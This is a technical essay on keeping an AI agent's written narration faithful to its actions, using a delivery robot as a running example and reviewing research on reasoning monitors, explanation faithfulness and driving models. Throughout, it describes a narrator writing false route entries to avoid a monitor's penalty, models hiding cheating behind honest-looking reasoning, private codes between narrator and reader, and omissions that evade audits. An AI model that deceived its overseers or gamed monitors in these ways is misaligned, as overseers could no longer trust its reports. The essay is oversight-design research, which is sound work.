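This result is weaker evidence against the reward than it first appears. The models learned by copying the investigator's explanations, and their training did not use the readers' predictions. Training therefore did not penalize wrong but confident claims, whereas a prediction reward would have penalized any claim that misled its reader. The experiment does show that copying good explanations is not enough.

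The same data worked better for a narrower task. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behavior, both came close to the accuracy of Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. A different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behavior as well as that model did itself. This is encouraging for a separate narrator, which has to learn about the planner from outside. But a narrator could learn to describe the planner's general habits instead of what happened on a given trip.

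### How much of the gain is about the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations can help without any special training. They asked 18 language models to make decisions from short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five reader models then predicted the decision on a similar profile that differed in one or two features. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

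normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the robot's example, the true entry raises accuracy from 0.75 to 1, so its normalized gain is 1. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations removed 11% to 37% of the readers' errors. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five readers.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may have been less favorable because the tasks differed. A decision based on a few listed features is easier to explain than an odd mistake in a long conversation. The robot's choice between two routes is more like the first, which is some reason for optimism. But the gain was smallest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, and explaining rule-breaking may be more like explaining those choices than a diagnosis.

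Much of the gain was also not specific to the model being explained. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the normalized gain, originally between 30% and 36%, fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, report a similar pattern for questions about a text. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B raised the share of that model's answers that a reader predicted exactly by 24 percentage points, and the share for two other models by an average of 18 points. The reasoning evidently contained facts that would help predict any competent model's answers.

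A robot's narrator could earn a reward in the same way by writing "Roadworks on Station Road, heavy crowds near the market." Those facts would help a reader predict the route of any sensible robot without revealing anything about this one. The operator can prevent this by giving the reader the same facts in both conditions. The operator can also have the reader use the entry to predict a second planner that never breaks rules. If the entry helps equally with both planners, it contains little about the one that made the trip.

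The gain also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations raised a weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger reader's by about 15. The stronger reader gained less because it already predicted better without explanations. A narrator trained with only a weak reader might learn to supply information a strong reader already knows, or claims only a weak reader would believe. Using several readers, with at least one kept out of training, would reveal either problem.

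### Paying for information about the action

A related reward measures how much the text reveals about the action, without asking about altered situations. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use it to keep a language model's reasoning informative about its answer. For each piece of reasoning, they compare the probability of the answer given that reasoning with its average probability given 16 pieces of reasoning about the same problem:

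information = ln *P*(answer | this reasoning) − ln [average of *P*(answer | each reasoning)]

For the robot, the comparison would use entries about different trips that looked alike to the overseers. Suppose the robot cut through the closed area, and a reader gives that route a probability of 0.9 after seeing the truthful entry, but 0.1 on average after seeing the comparison entries. The reward for the truthful entry is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the entry is instead "Took Mill Street around the closed area" and the probability falls to 0.02, the reward is ln(0.02/0.1), or about −1.6.

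Such information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. Anwar and colleagues show that information about the action is the sum of two parts, information about whether the action has the property the monitor looks for, and information about everything else. A narrator could raise the total by reporting which pavement the robot used and how fast it drove, without revealing whether the area was closed.

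The experiments are still encouraging. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks in which cheating earned full marks. In one, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a maths problem. When the reward also included a monitor's approval of the reasoning, the models learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked honest. Adding the information reward kept the monitor accurate. The models stopped cheating on the programming task and never started on the maths task. On the third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, they cheated less but did not stop.

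This is probably the closest test of an accuracy reward working against an acceptability reward, but its success may not carry over to the robot. The models produced both the reasoning and the answer, so they could satisfy both rewards by solving the problem honestly. A narrator with a frozen planner can't do that after a cut, so it has to give up either the monitor's approval or the reward for information.

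The information reward also restored the monitor's accuracy on a model that had already learned to cheat and hide it. Anwar and colleagues removed the rewards for passing the tests and pleasing the monitor, and added a penalty for changing the answers. The monitor's accuracy returned to about 79%, roughly its level before any reinforcement learning.

### Rebuilding internal activity from a description

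A narrator could also describe what happens inside the planner, if the planner is a neural network. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The describing model earns more when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the originals:

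reward = −(squared distance between original and rebuilt activations)

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measured success by how much of the variation in the activations the rebuilt versions reproduced. This share reached 60% to 80% for three Claude models. The descriptions also helped an automated investigator find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

This reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues created a readable starting point by training both components on summaries written by Claude, and they penalized drift from it. The descriptions still contained many false details, such as a named source that wasn't in the original text.

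*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested how much the truth of the starting summaries matters. It compared two such pairs of components trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first pair reproduced 70% of the variation and the second 68%, but when Claude checked their final descriptions against the text, it rated 7.6% of the first pair's claims as correct and only 0.7% of the second's. One likely reason the second pair still scored well is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word alone may account for much of the activation. The experiment shows that a description can score well on reconstruction while nearly everything in it is false, although Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and Anthropic's descriptions of Claude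 Opus 4.6 were correct far more often.

The reward also weights each fact by how much it changes the numbers in the planner's state, regardless of how much it matters to an overseer. Suppose that state consists of 1,000 independent numbers that vary equally, and one of them records whether the path crosses a closed area. Leaving that fact out of the description would lower the share reproduced by only 0.001.

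Describing activity also differs from explaining an action. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict how edits to a prompt would change Gemma's behavior, with and without these descriptions. It scored 0.808 with them and 0.814 without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behavior, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. Reconstruction therefore looks more useful for a narrator as a source of leads for an engineer to check than as the main reward.

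### Earning the reward without informing the overseers

A narrator can score well on prediction if the altered situations rarely involve disallowed actions. If only one situation in 20 can reveal a cut, leaving it out lowers the narrator's score by only 0.05 points. An example from Mayne and colleagues shows how specific the test has to be. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Changing the weather or the number of victims might never have revealed that GPT-5.2 wasn't following the principle it cited.

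Hase and Potts partly dealt with this by selecting model-written questions where the trained model and the reader disagreed about the correct answer, so the reader had to rely on the reasoning. The robot's operator could similarly favor situations where the planner does something a rule-abiding planner would not. The engineer can find these easily by searching reruns with thousands of altered maps and schedules, without waiting for a real violation.

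The narrator and the reader can develop a private code whenever they can adapt to each other. For example, "Took Mill Street around the closed area" without a full stop might come to mean that the planner cut through the closed area. The reader would then predict the planner perfectly while the overseers believed the false route. Anwar and colleagues report anecdotal signs of these codes when a model served as its own reader, and they suggest using an outside model instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their two components together and looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

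For the robot, paraphrasing each entry before a frozen reader sees it would remove codes based on punctuation or word choice, but not every private meaning. A narrator could still learn by trial and error that the phrase "a brisk trip" makes this reader predict a cut. Human readers would have to make some of the predictions to catch that.

An entry can also support correct predictions while giving the wrong reason. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues describe, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. But when the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Tests that never changed the order would have supported the wrong explanation. Likewise, if the robot is usually late on Fridays, "Crosses the closed area on Fridays" will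 predict most of its crossings. To separate the two causes, the engineer has to rerun the planner with the robot early on a Friday and late on a Tuesday.

A correct reason may still fail to alert anyone. A capable reader could work out from "Took the quickest route because the delivery was late" that the robot will cross a closed area when it is late, but an overseer skimming a page of entries probably wouldn't. This becomes a serious problem if the operator keeps the monitor's one-point penalty for mentioning a crossing. The table gives total scores for the trip in the first example when the operator multiplies the prediction reward by 2 or by 8.

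| Entry after a cut | Prediction reward | Monitor's penalty | Total at weight 2 | Total at weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossed the closed area to save time" | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Took Mill Street around the closed area" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Took the quickest route because the delivery was late" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

When the prediction reward has a weight of 2, the monitor's penalty outweighs it, and the false route scores higher than the plain admission. Above a weight of 4, the admission scores higher than the false route, but the indirect entry still scores one point more than the admission at any weight. A private code would have the same advantage. Without the monitor's penalty, the admission and the indirect entry would tie, and a small reward for naming the streets the robot used would then put the admission ahead.

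## Keeping approval rewards away from the monitored narration

An operator can try to outweigh the monitor's penalty with a larger accuracy reward, but the balance then has to be right for every kind of trip. The alternative is to keep the penalty, and every other score for how the text reads, away from the log that the overseers rely on. Engineers can do this in several ways, which differ in what training still updates, what drawbacks they have, and how the pressure to write acceptable text can return.

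### Using the monitor only to detect

The operator can keep the monitor running but freeze the narrator, so that the narrator cannot learn to write more reassuring entries. When the monitor flags an entry, someone checks that trip's position log, which the narrator does not write. If the log confirms a cut, training penalizes the planner for the route.

OpenAI applies part of this rule to its language models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that the company has a policy against grading the models' written reasoning during training, although it has broken this policy by accident.

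The main drawback is the auditing. A monitor can score every entry with almost no effort, while confirming a cut takes position data and somebody's time. The operator also loses an easy way to correct misconduct that the position log can't show, such as crossing the area for a forbidden reason.

The choice of trips to audit can still put pressure on the narration. Suppose a cut is worth 0.3 points to the planner and the operator audits only flagged trips. A deduction slightly above 0.3 stops the cuts that the narrator reports. But no deduction stops cuts through a back alley that the narrator never mentions, because nobody audits those trips. If the operator also audits a random 5% of all trips, the planner loses 0.05 times the deduction on average for each alley cut, so the deduction has to exceed 6 points to stop them.

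A frozen narrator also goes out of date, because as the planner changes, it may take routes that the narrator has never described. The operator can retrain the narrator on entries written from the position logs of audited trips, as long as those entries include the cuts.

### Separate texts for overseers and customers

Customers want a short, polite message, so the operator has good reason to train a model to write one. In this arrangement, a frozen record writer produces the log, and a presenter with its own weights turns the log into a message and learns from customers' ratings.

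Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others have proposed a similar split for language models, called "Shoggoth+Face" after a monster from horror fiction that wears a friendly mask. One model reasons, and a second reads the reasoning and writes the answer that users see. Training for pleasant answers then applies to the second model. In *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a forum discussion, one commenter suggests repeating the split at every step of a long task. The model would think in private about how to win approval, then submit a step for grading, and a monitor would read the private thinking.

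The split has drawbacks for a language model. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, another forum post, points out that it is hard to tell which of the two models deserves credit for a good answer, and that switching between them slows the system. A footnote mentions an experiment in which training two separate models helped keep penalties on the answers from changing the reasoning, but it gives no figures. Neither drawback matters much for the robot, because its record writer works after the trip and receives no reward, so nobody has to divide the credit.

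In a planner-and-narrator agent, it is easy to get the split between reasoner and presenter backwards. A reasoning model produces unpolished text as it works, and the developer adds a presenter. The robot's planner writes nothing, so the narrator is the only component that produces text, and an operator will want to polish that text. If overseers read the polished version, they are reading a presenter's output and have no reasoner's text to compare it with.

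Language models give some idea of how much a presenter can leave out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and compared their reasoning with their answers. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a monitor reading only the answer would have missed it. For two of the models the figure was above 90%. Cases where only the answer acknowledged the influence made up just 0.5%. In each model the same weights wrote both texts, so the study measures how far the texts differ, not how well separation works. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither text acknowledged it, so even the reasoning needs to be backed up by an audit.

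Separate weights are not enough if the record writer and the presenter learn from the same score. Suppose the presenter passes on half of the cuts in the log and loses a point for each one that reaches a customer. If the operator also uses that score to update the record writer, each honest entry about a cut lowers the score by half a point on average, so the record writer learns to leave cuts out of the log and the presenter never reads about them. The operator must therefore use the ratings to train only the presenter, and must not use them to choose between versions of the record writer.

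Keeping two texts also makes it possible to compare them, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests treating any divergence between them as a sign of omitted reasoning. The robot's operator could have a program flag every trip on which the log names the closed area but the customer's message names another route. The flags should go to a person and should not be used in either model's reward.

Some developers already treat raw reasoning and the text users read as separate outputs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models show users only summaries of their reasoning, and Anthropic's interface can return the raw reasoning, a summary or neither. Users can't complain about reasoning they never see, so hiding it removes one source of pressure. But hiding it does not by itself separate the weights.

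### Tying the narrator to the planner's internals

Another approach is to make the narrator look at whatever the planner looks at. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) describe an early example, a driving system, in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalizations, which only justify its output after the fact. Both kinds can reassure a passenger, but the researchers argue that a rationalization is less useful for understanding what caused the behavior.

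Their controller, which acts as the planner, takes the last four camera frames and the car's recent motion and predicts acceleration and change of course. It divides each image into a grid of 240 regions and gives each region an attention weight that determines how much it contributes to the prediction. The weights sum to one. A second network, the explainer, receives the controller's output and image features and writes a description and a reason, such as "the car slows down because the light is red".

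The team built three versions of the explainer. The first uses the controller's attention weights directly, so the two networks share them. The second computes its own weights but pays a penalty for departing from the controller's. With *c_i* for the controller's weight on region *i* and *e_i* for the explainer's, the penalty for one frame is

penalty = *λ* Σ_i *c_i* (ln *c_i* − ln *e_i*)

The drift penalty uses the same divergence. If the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on a traffic light and 0.2 on the road, and the explainer does the reverse, the sum is about 0.83. If they agree, it is zero. The third version computes its own attention weights without a penalty, and Kim and colleagues call its output rationalization. They trained the controller first and froze it while they trained the explainer, so no version of the explainer could change the driving.

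The training data consisted of 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of driving, with more than 26,000 annotated actions. The annotators, who had not driven the cars, watched the videos, imagined they were driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why.

The softly matched explainer reproduced these reasons best. It scored 69.5 on a standard measure of similarity to the human text, compared with 66.1 for shared attention and 62.0 for rationalization. Much of that lead may come from the controller. The two higher scores were obtained with a controller that had also been trained to concentrate its attention on few regions, and the rationalizing version was never tested with it. With the ordinary controller, the three scores were 64.2, 62.2 and 62.0. Concentrating attention also raised the average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

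Human judges then rated the reasons for 250 clips. At least two of three judges accepted 66.0% of the reasons from the softly matched version, 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the reasons from the shared version. The first two differ by five clips, which could easily be chance. The version most tightly linked to the controller came last. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller attends to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could have been, and that this may confuse the explainer. A developer who chose between the versions by human approval might have dropped the one that shared the controller's attention.

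They acknowledge that the main weakness is the labels, which are themselves rationalizations. Nobody can ask a controller why it acted, so observers wrote the labels about a human driver. The explainer learns to attend to the same regions as the controller and then to write what an onlooker would have written. They also warn that a region with high attention may have had no effect on the output. An earlier method tested for this by deleting regions and keeping only those that changed the output, which removed about 60% of the high-attention area. They left that test for future work.

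Later research has the same aim but uses different tests. Manalu and colleagues measured influence directly by editing the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a reward that doesn't require labels from onlookers. Driving models such as Alpamayo-R1, however, still learn from such labels.

For the robot, this arrangement would give the narrator access to the planner's information about the "closed" sign. If the narrator left out a cut through the closed area, lack of access couldn't be the reason, but access alone doesn't make it report the cut. If the operator trained it on the couriers' old logs, it could use the information about the sign and still write "Took Mill Street around the closed area." Connecting the narrator to the planner's internals helps only if the narrator is trained on labels that include the cuts.

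### Making the planner act on the text

If the planner has to act on what the narrator writes, the text cannot easily diverge from the action. *NaviDriveVLM* (Tao, Taghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system divided this way. A large, frozen vision-language model, the Navigator, receives images from around the car, data on the car's motion and a command such as "slight left". It writes a description of the scene, a recommended action and a reason for it. A smaller model, the Driver, receives this text with the front camera image, the motion data and the command, and learns to reproduce the recorded driver's path. Training updates only the Driver, so no score influences what the Navigator writes.

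The average path error over three seconds was 0.46 metres, against 0.60 metres for a single model without a Navigator. That model was four times the size of the Driver, and Tao and colleagues trained it by adjusting only a small set of added weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. They also tested individual inputs, but kept the text in every version. Adding the command helped far more than adding the images, but the command came from the path that the recorded driver went on to take, so it revealed part of the answer. They did not score the text, because they consider its correctness subjective and hard to quantify, and they did not edit it to see whether the Driver would follow the changes.

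That missing test matters because the Driver has other inputs and could learn to ignore the text. The explanation the overseers read would then have no more influence on the action than one written afterwards. If the Driver does follow the text, an error in it misdirects the planner as well as misleading the reader. Suppose the robot's narrator mistakes a parked lorry for a roadblock and writes "Mill Street is blocked, cross the closed area." Written after the trip, this would only be a false log entry, but here the robot crosses the closed area and the log matches its route.

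In October 2026, Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, measured how strongly text should steer a driving model. They used Alpamayo-1.5 and kept it frozen. Its action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a path in ten steps. At each step they computed the refinement twice, once with the written reason in the model's stored state and once with only the reason removed, and combined the two:

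step used = step without text + *w* × (step with text − step without text)

At *w* = 1 this is the original model, and at *w* = 0 the text has no influence on the path. If the path would bend 10 degrees to the left without the text and 30 degrees with it, a *w* of 0.5 gives 20 degrees and a *w* of 2 gives 50.

They also trained a small controller to choose *w* at every step. With the model frozen and the random numbers fixed, the same choices always produce the same path, so they could try each value of *w* at one step, finish the path, and score it against the recorded drive. The controller learned to predict these scores from 120 scenes. The table gives the error of the planned paths on 358 other scenes, and the results when the model drove through 300 simulated scenes.

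| Influence of the text | Path error compared with the original | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0) | 3.3% lower | 243 | 21 |
| Half (*w* = 0.5) | 10.3% lower | 254 | 10 |
| Full (*w* = 1, the original) | | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 16.5% lower | 262 | 7 |

At full strength, the text made the planned paths slightly worse than no text did, but removing it led to more collisions when the model drove. The text seems to carry useful information, but the original model follows it too closely in some scenes. In one example, the text included an instruction to change lanes where the road did not allow it, and the original model left the recorded path to follow it. In another, the planned path at full strength ran far beyond where the recorded driver had gone even though the text seemed correct, so checking the text's accuracy would not have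 caught the error.

The ten-scene lead over the original is less certain than the path-error results. Each model drove each scene once, and if the two sets of runs were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least ten scenes about one time in four. The best fixed value also depends on the test. On driving scenes from Waymo, where people had rated possible paths, half strength did slightly worse than full strength.

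Seo and Joa's aim of better driving can conflict with oversight. Lowering *w* protects the car from a bad reason, but it also makes the reason a less reliable guide to the car's path. When a controller changes *w* from step to step, someone who reads "changing to the left lane" can no longer tell whether the sentence had any effect. Operators of such a controller should at least store the values of *w* next to the text.

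A stricter version is possible with the robot, though nobody seems to have tested it. The narrator would name the streets, an ordinary program would turn the names into a route on the map, and the planner would only steer around obstacles along that route. It would then be very hard for the robot to cross the closed area unless the text named it. Because the program only looks up street names, the narrator also couldn't send it instructions in a private code, which a learned planner might pick up. But the text would determine only the route, so the narrator could still give a false reason for choosing it. Training this narrator on deliveries would also train it to take shortcuts, because it would now do part of the planning.

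### An untrained narrator and a simplified planner

The decision-tree method of Zhang and colleagues avoids pressure on the narrator by not training it. The method trains only the tree, which imitates the planner and is scored on how often it chooses the planner's action. Fitting takes several rounds because the tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the planner seldom meets. Each round adds the actions the planner would take in those situations to the data and fits the tree again.

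The explanations helped people predict the agent's next move. With one of them, participants' odds of predicting correctly were about four times as high as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with an explanation that a language model wrote from sample states and actions. But participants showed no clear preference when asked which of the two kinds of explanation was more helpful, so training on their ratings would have done little to favor the kind that improved predictions.

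The tree limits what the narrator can report. It needs a list of named features and can't use camera images, so the robot's engineer would have to supply facts such as the minutes of delay and whether an area is closed. If the list leaves out the closed area, no explanation will mention it. The tests also cover only the current decision. The explanations supported a correct prediction of the agent's next move only 40% of the time in some rescue game situations where the agent was about to finish what it was doing. The tree also records correlations rather than causes.

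A tree can match the planner on most trips and still miss the ones where it breaks the rule, which matter most. If the planner cuts through on 10% of trips, a tree that always predicts Mill Street agrees with it 90% of the time, and the narrator will describe a robot that never breaks the rule. If the planner cuts through on 1% of trips, the same tree agrees 99% of the time. The engineer therefore has to measure the match on the cuts alone, and measure it again whenever the planner changes.

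Pressure can still enter if an engineer keeps rewording the language model's prompt until the explanations sound better.

### Readability, privacy and harmful content

Some pressure on narration is legitimate. Overseers need logs they can read, and a log may contain a customer's address or describe a bystander. A language model's reasoning may also contain offensive or dangerous material. A stronger argument, from Korbak and colleagues, is that supervising a language model's reasoning might make it reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They accept that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and warn that firmly committing not to supervise reasoning could rule out better safety methods.

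Most of these needs can be met after the narration is written. A program can replace names and addresses with codes before anyone opens the log. Access rules can restrict who sees the original, and a second model can translate it or tidy it up. If the second model hides a cut, reviewers can still check the original. Training the narrator to omit such details would leave no complete record, and it might learn to omit other things too. For example, a narrator penalized for mentioning a bystander could also stop reporting that the robot drove through a crowd.

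Readability is the hardest need to meet this way, because a record that starts out incomprehensible may be impossible to fix. The safest remedy is probably to teach the record writer style before it goes into service, using clear example entries that describe cuts as plainly as ordinary trips, and then to freeze the writer. Any later score for style would have to treat truthful entries about a cut and about Mill Street alike. The operator can test this by giving the grader pairs of such entries.

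The argument about safer reasoning hardly applies to the robot, because a better-worded log written after the trip can't improve the route. The argument applies more strongly if the planner acts on the text.

Hiding the original narration from users also has a drawback. In the forum discussion of OpenAI's research, one commenter describes struggling with a model whose reasoning was hidden. The commenter then saw from another model's visible reasoning that the task needed longer reasoning than the first model was producing. But Korbak and colleagues expect that showing reasoning to the public would create legal and reputational pressure to make it look safe, and they don't recommend for or against showing it. The robot's operator could let customers read the log on request without giving them a way to rate it.

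### Choosing for the delivery robot

The robot's operator can start by using the monitor only for detection and giving customers a separately trained message. These measures can be combined, and neither needs access to the planner's internals. The position log shows which route the robot took, and a decision tree can suggest possible reasons for it, because the choice between two streets depends on a few facts that an engineer can list. Attention matching adds little without truthful labels. A planner that acts on the text is worth considering mainly for a new robot, because an existing robot's planner would have to be rebuilt.

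| Arrangement | What training updates | What stays frozen | Main cost | What can still leak | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects but never rewards | Planner, from audited routes | Narrator | Audits, including random ones | Cuts of a kind the narrator never reports | Always, if position logs exist |
| Record for overseers, message for customers | Presenter, from customers' ratings | Record writer | A second model | A shared score, or raters who see the record | When customers rate the text |
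| Narrator matched to the planner's attention | Narrator, from written reasons | Planner | Access to internals, perhaps worse steering | Omissions in the written reasons | When truthful reasons for cuts are available |
| Planner acts on the text | Planner | Narrator | A new planner, and routes that depend on correct text | A planner that ignores the text or reads it as a code | When designing a new robot |
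| Untrained narrator explains a decision tree | Tree, from the planner's choices | Planner and narrator | Listing the features, refitting after each change | Cuts that the tree fails to imitate, rewording of the prompt | When overseers need reasons as well as routes |

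## Testing whether narration still depends on the planner

An arrangement that ought to keep the robot's log accurate can still fail if the planner ignores the text it receives or the narrator ignores the route. The operator can find out by changing what one component receives and watching what the other produces. The tests are most useful in this order:

1. If the planner reads the narration, edit the text and see whether the action changes.
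2. If the narrator writes after the planner has chosen, change the plan or the planner's state and see whether the text changes.
3. In either case, change the scene and check both outputs.
4. On unaltered runs, compare the manoeuvre that the text states with the one the agent carries out.
5. Before and after training, compare how often the narration reports disallowed actions with how often it reports harmless actions that are just as rare.

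If an agent produces text and action in parallel from shared layers, neither output is an input to the other, so the operator can start by changing the scene.

### Editing text that the planner reads

The engineer lets the agent write its text, replaces it with an edited version, and lets the planner continue with the same images, motion data and random numbers. Two controls are necessary. Putting the unedited text back through the same procedure should leave the path as it was, and if it doesn't, the procedure itself is disturbing the model. A paraphrase shows how much the path moves when only the wording changes. With *D* for the distance between two paths,

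effect of an edit = *D*(path after the edit, original path) − *D*(path after a paraphrase, original path)

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST reported this test on four driving models, using 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision it stated. To change the decision, they inserted one from another scene, had a language model rewrite the original, or negated it with a template. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the camera effect.

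| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

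Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did, while the reverse was true for Alpamayo-1.5. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text had little effect, perhaps because the model could reach the same decision from the images, but changing the decision stated in the text moved the path by about half a metre or more. Testing only by deletion would therefore have wrongly suggested that Alpamayo-1.5 ignores its text.

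Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the most effective change to a stated decision had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But a small effect doesn't necessarily mean weak coupling, because many of the stated manoeuvres are themselves small. A model that followed a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move its path by only a metre or so, far less than it would with its cameras blanked. The camera effect is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't establish how large the text's effect should be. The distance also shows only that the path moved, not that it moved as the text directed.

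Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did measure the direction of the text's effect. They tested three of the same models in a driving simulator and describe the influence of Alpamayo-1.5's text on its plans as strong. On an empty road, a text about a stopped car shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and a text telling it to accelerate lengthened that distance by 0.08 metres. When they inserted the stopped-car text at every step of a drive, the model's car had covered 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds. The effects on Alpamayo-R1's plans were three to five times weaker.

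The text can override what the cameras show. Nguyen and colleagues kept telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the kerb, and it hit the pedestrian in all four runs. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Simulated images were unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models, which probably weakened their vision and exaggerated the influence of the text.

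A test of ORION shows why scrambled text is a useful third control. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written just before braking and inserted it throughout another drive. The planned distance fell at 81.9% of steps with the original text, 81.4% with its words in random order, and 90.4% with the single word "depicts" repeated, so the text was changing the path, but not through its meaning.

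Other planners do respond to meaning. In *GridDriver* (2026), editing the explanation that precedes the plan steered the car, and hazard warnings shortened the planned distance even when there was no hazard. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) sets up a test for an arrangement closer to the robot's, with a separate reasoning model outside a frozen driving planner. The reasoning model may state only independently checkable facts about the scene, and the researchers measure how those facts change the planner's candidate paths. They first improve the planner's choice of paths without the facts, so that they don't credit the text with gains that better path selection could provide.

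### Removing the reasoning altogether

*More Than Meets the Eye* suggests that written reasoning is a byproduct of training, based mainly on another kind of test, in which researchers remove a source of information and retrain the model. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples from real drives that separates the images, a text with the car's motion and route, the written reasoning, and the path. They trained versions of one vision-language model with different parts missing and scored their three-second plans on the benchmark's own scale, where higher is better. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car followed the plans.

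| Training data | Score for the plans alone | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No motion or route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning changed almost nothing. The researchers also replaced the decision in the complete model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the scores fell by only about 0.2 points. They propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that current training teaches these models to plan from motion and route data and make little use of the images or their own reasoning.

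Two further tests support the claim about motion data. When the researchers gave a model false data showing the car drifting sideways at a tenth of its speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false drift would have carried the car. When they mirrored the record of the car's recent motion, the model's description contradicted its plan in every output they inspected. For example, it would correctly describe a left turn but plan a right turn.

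But the scores are a weak test of whether reasoning matters, since a model with no images did as well as the complete one. If a car can score well by extrapolating its own motion for three seconds, images and reasoning can't improve the score much. An average score can also stay the same while individual paths change, so Manalu and colleagues measured how far each path moved. They also point out that comparing a model trained with reasoning to one trained without it doesn't show whether the first model uses its own text, because the two are different models. Replacing the decision comes closer to showing that, but the researchers reported only the effect on the scores.

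Additional reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples did not restore the link between the text and the plan, and the researchers conclude that the disconnect is fundamental to how people now train such models. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because its rewards covered position, speed and format, and none compared the text with the plan. Alpamayo-R1's agreement reward does make that comparison.

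Also, the hypothesis is that the plan doesn't depend on the text, whereas the robot's overseers need the text to depend on the plan. When a narrator writes after the trip, the hypothesis is true by design, and this does no harm as long as the overseers' condition is met.

### Changing the plan under a narrator that writes afterwards

For the delivery robot, the engineer takes a finished trip along Mill Street and gives the narrator a route through the closed area instead, keeping the address and the weather the same. The entry should now include the crossing of the closed area. As controls, the engineer can supply the original route again and a trivially different one, such as a route along the other pavement of Mill Street. If the entry varies as much under the controls as under the new route, the change in the text is little evidence that the narration depends on the planner.

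The shortcut saves six minutes, so giving the narrator the new route with the old arrival time would make its inputs conflict. It is better to rerun the trip in simulation so that the route and time match, and then to change each one separately. If the narration changes with the time but not with the route, the narrator is only guessing the route from the time.

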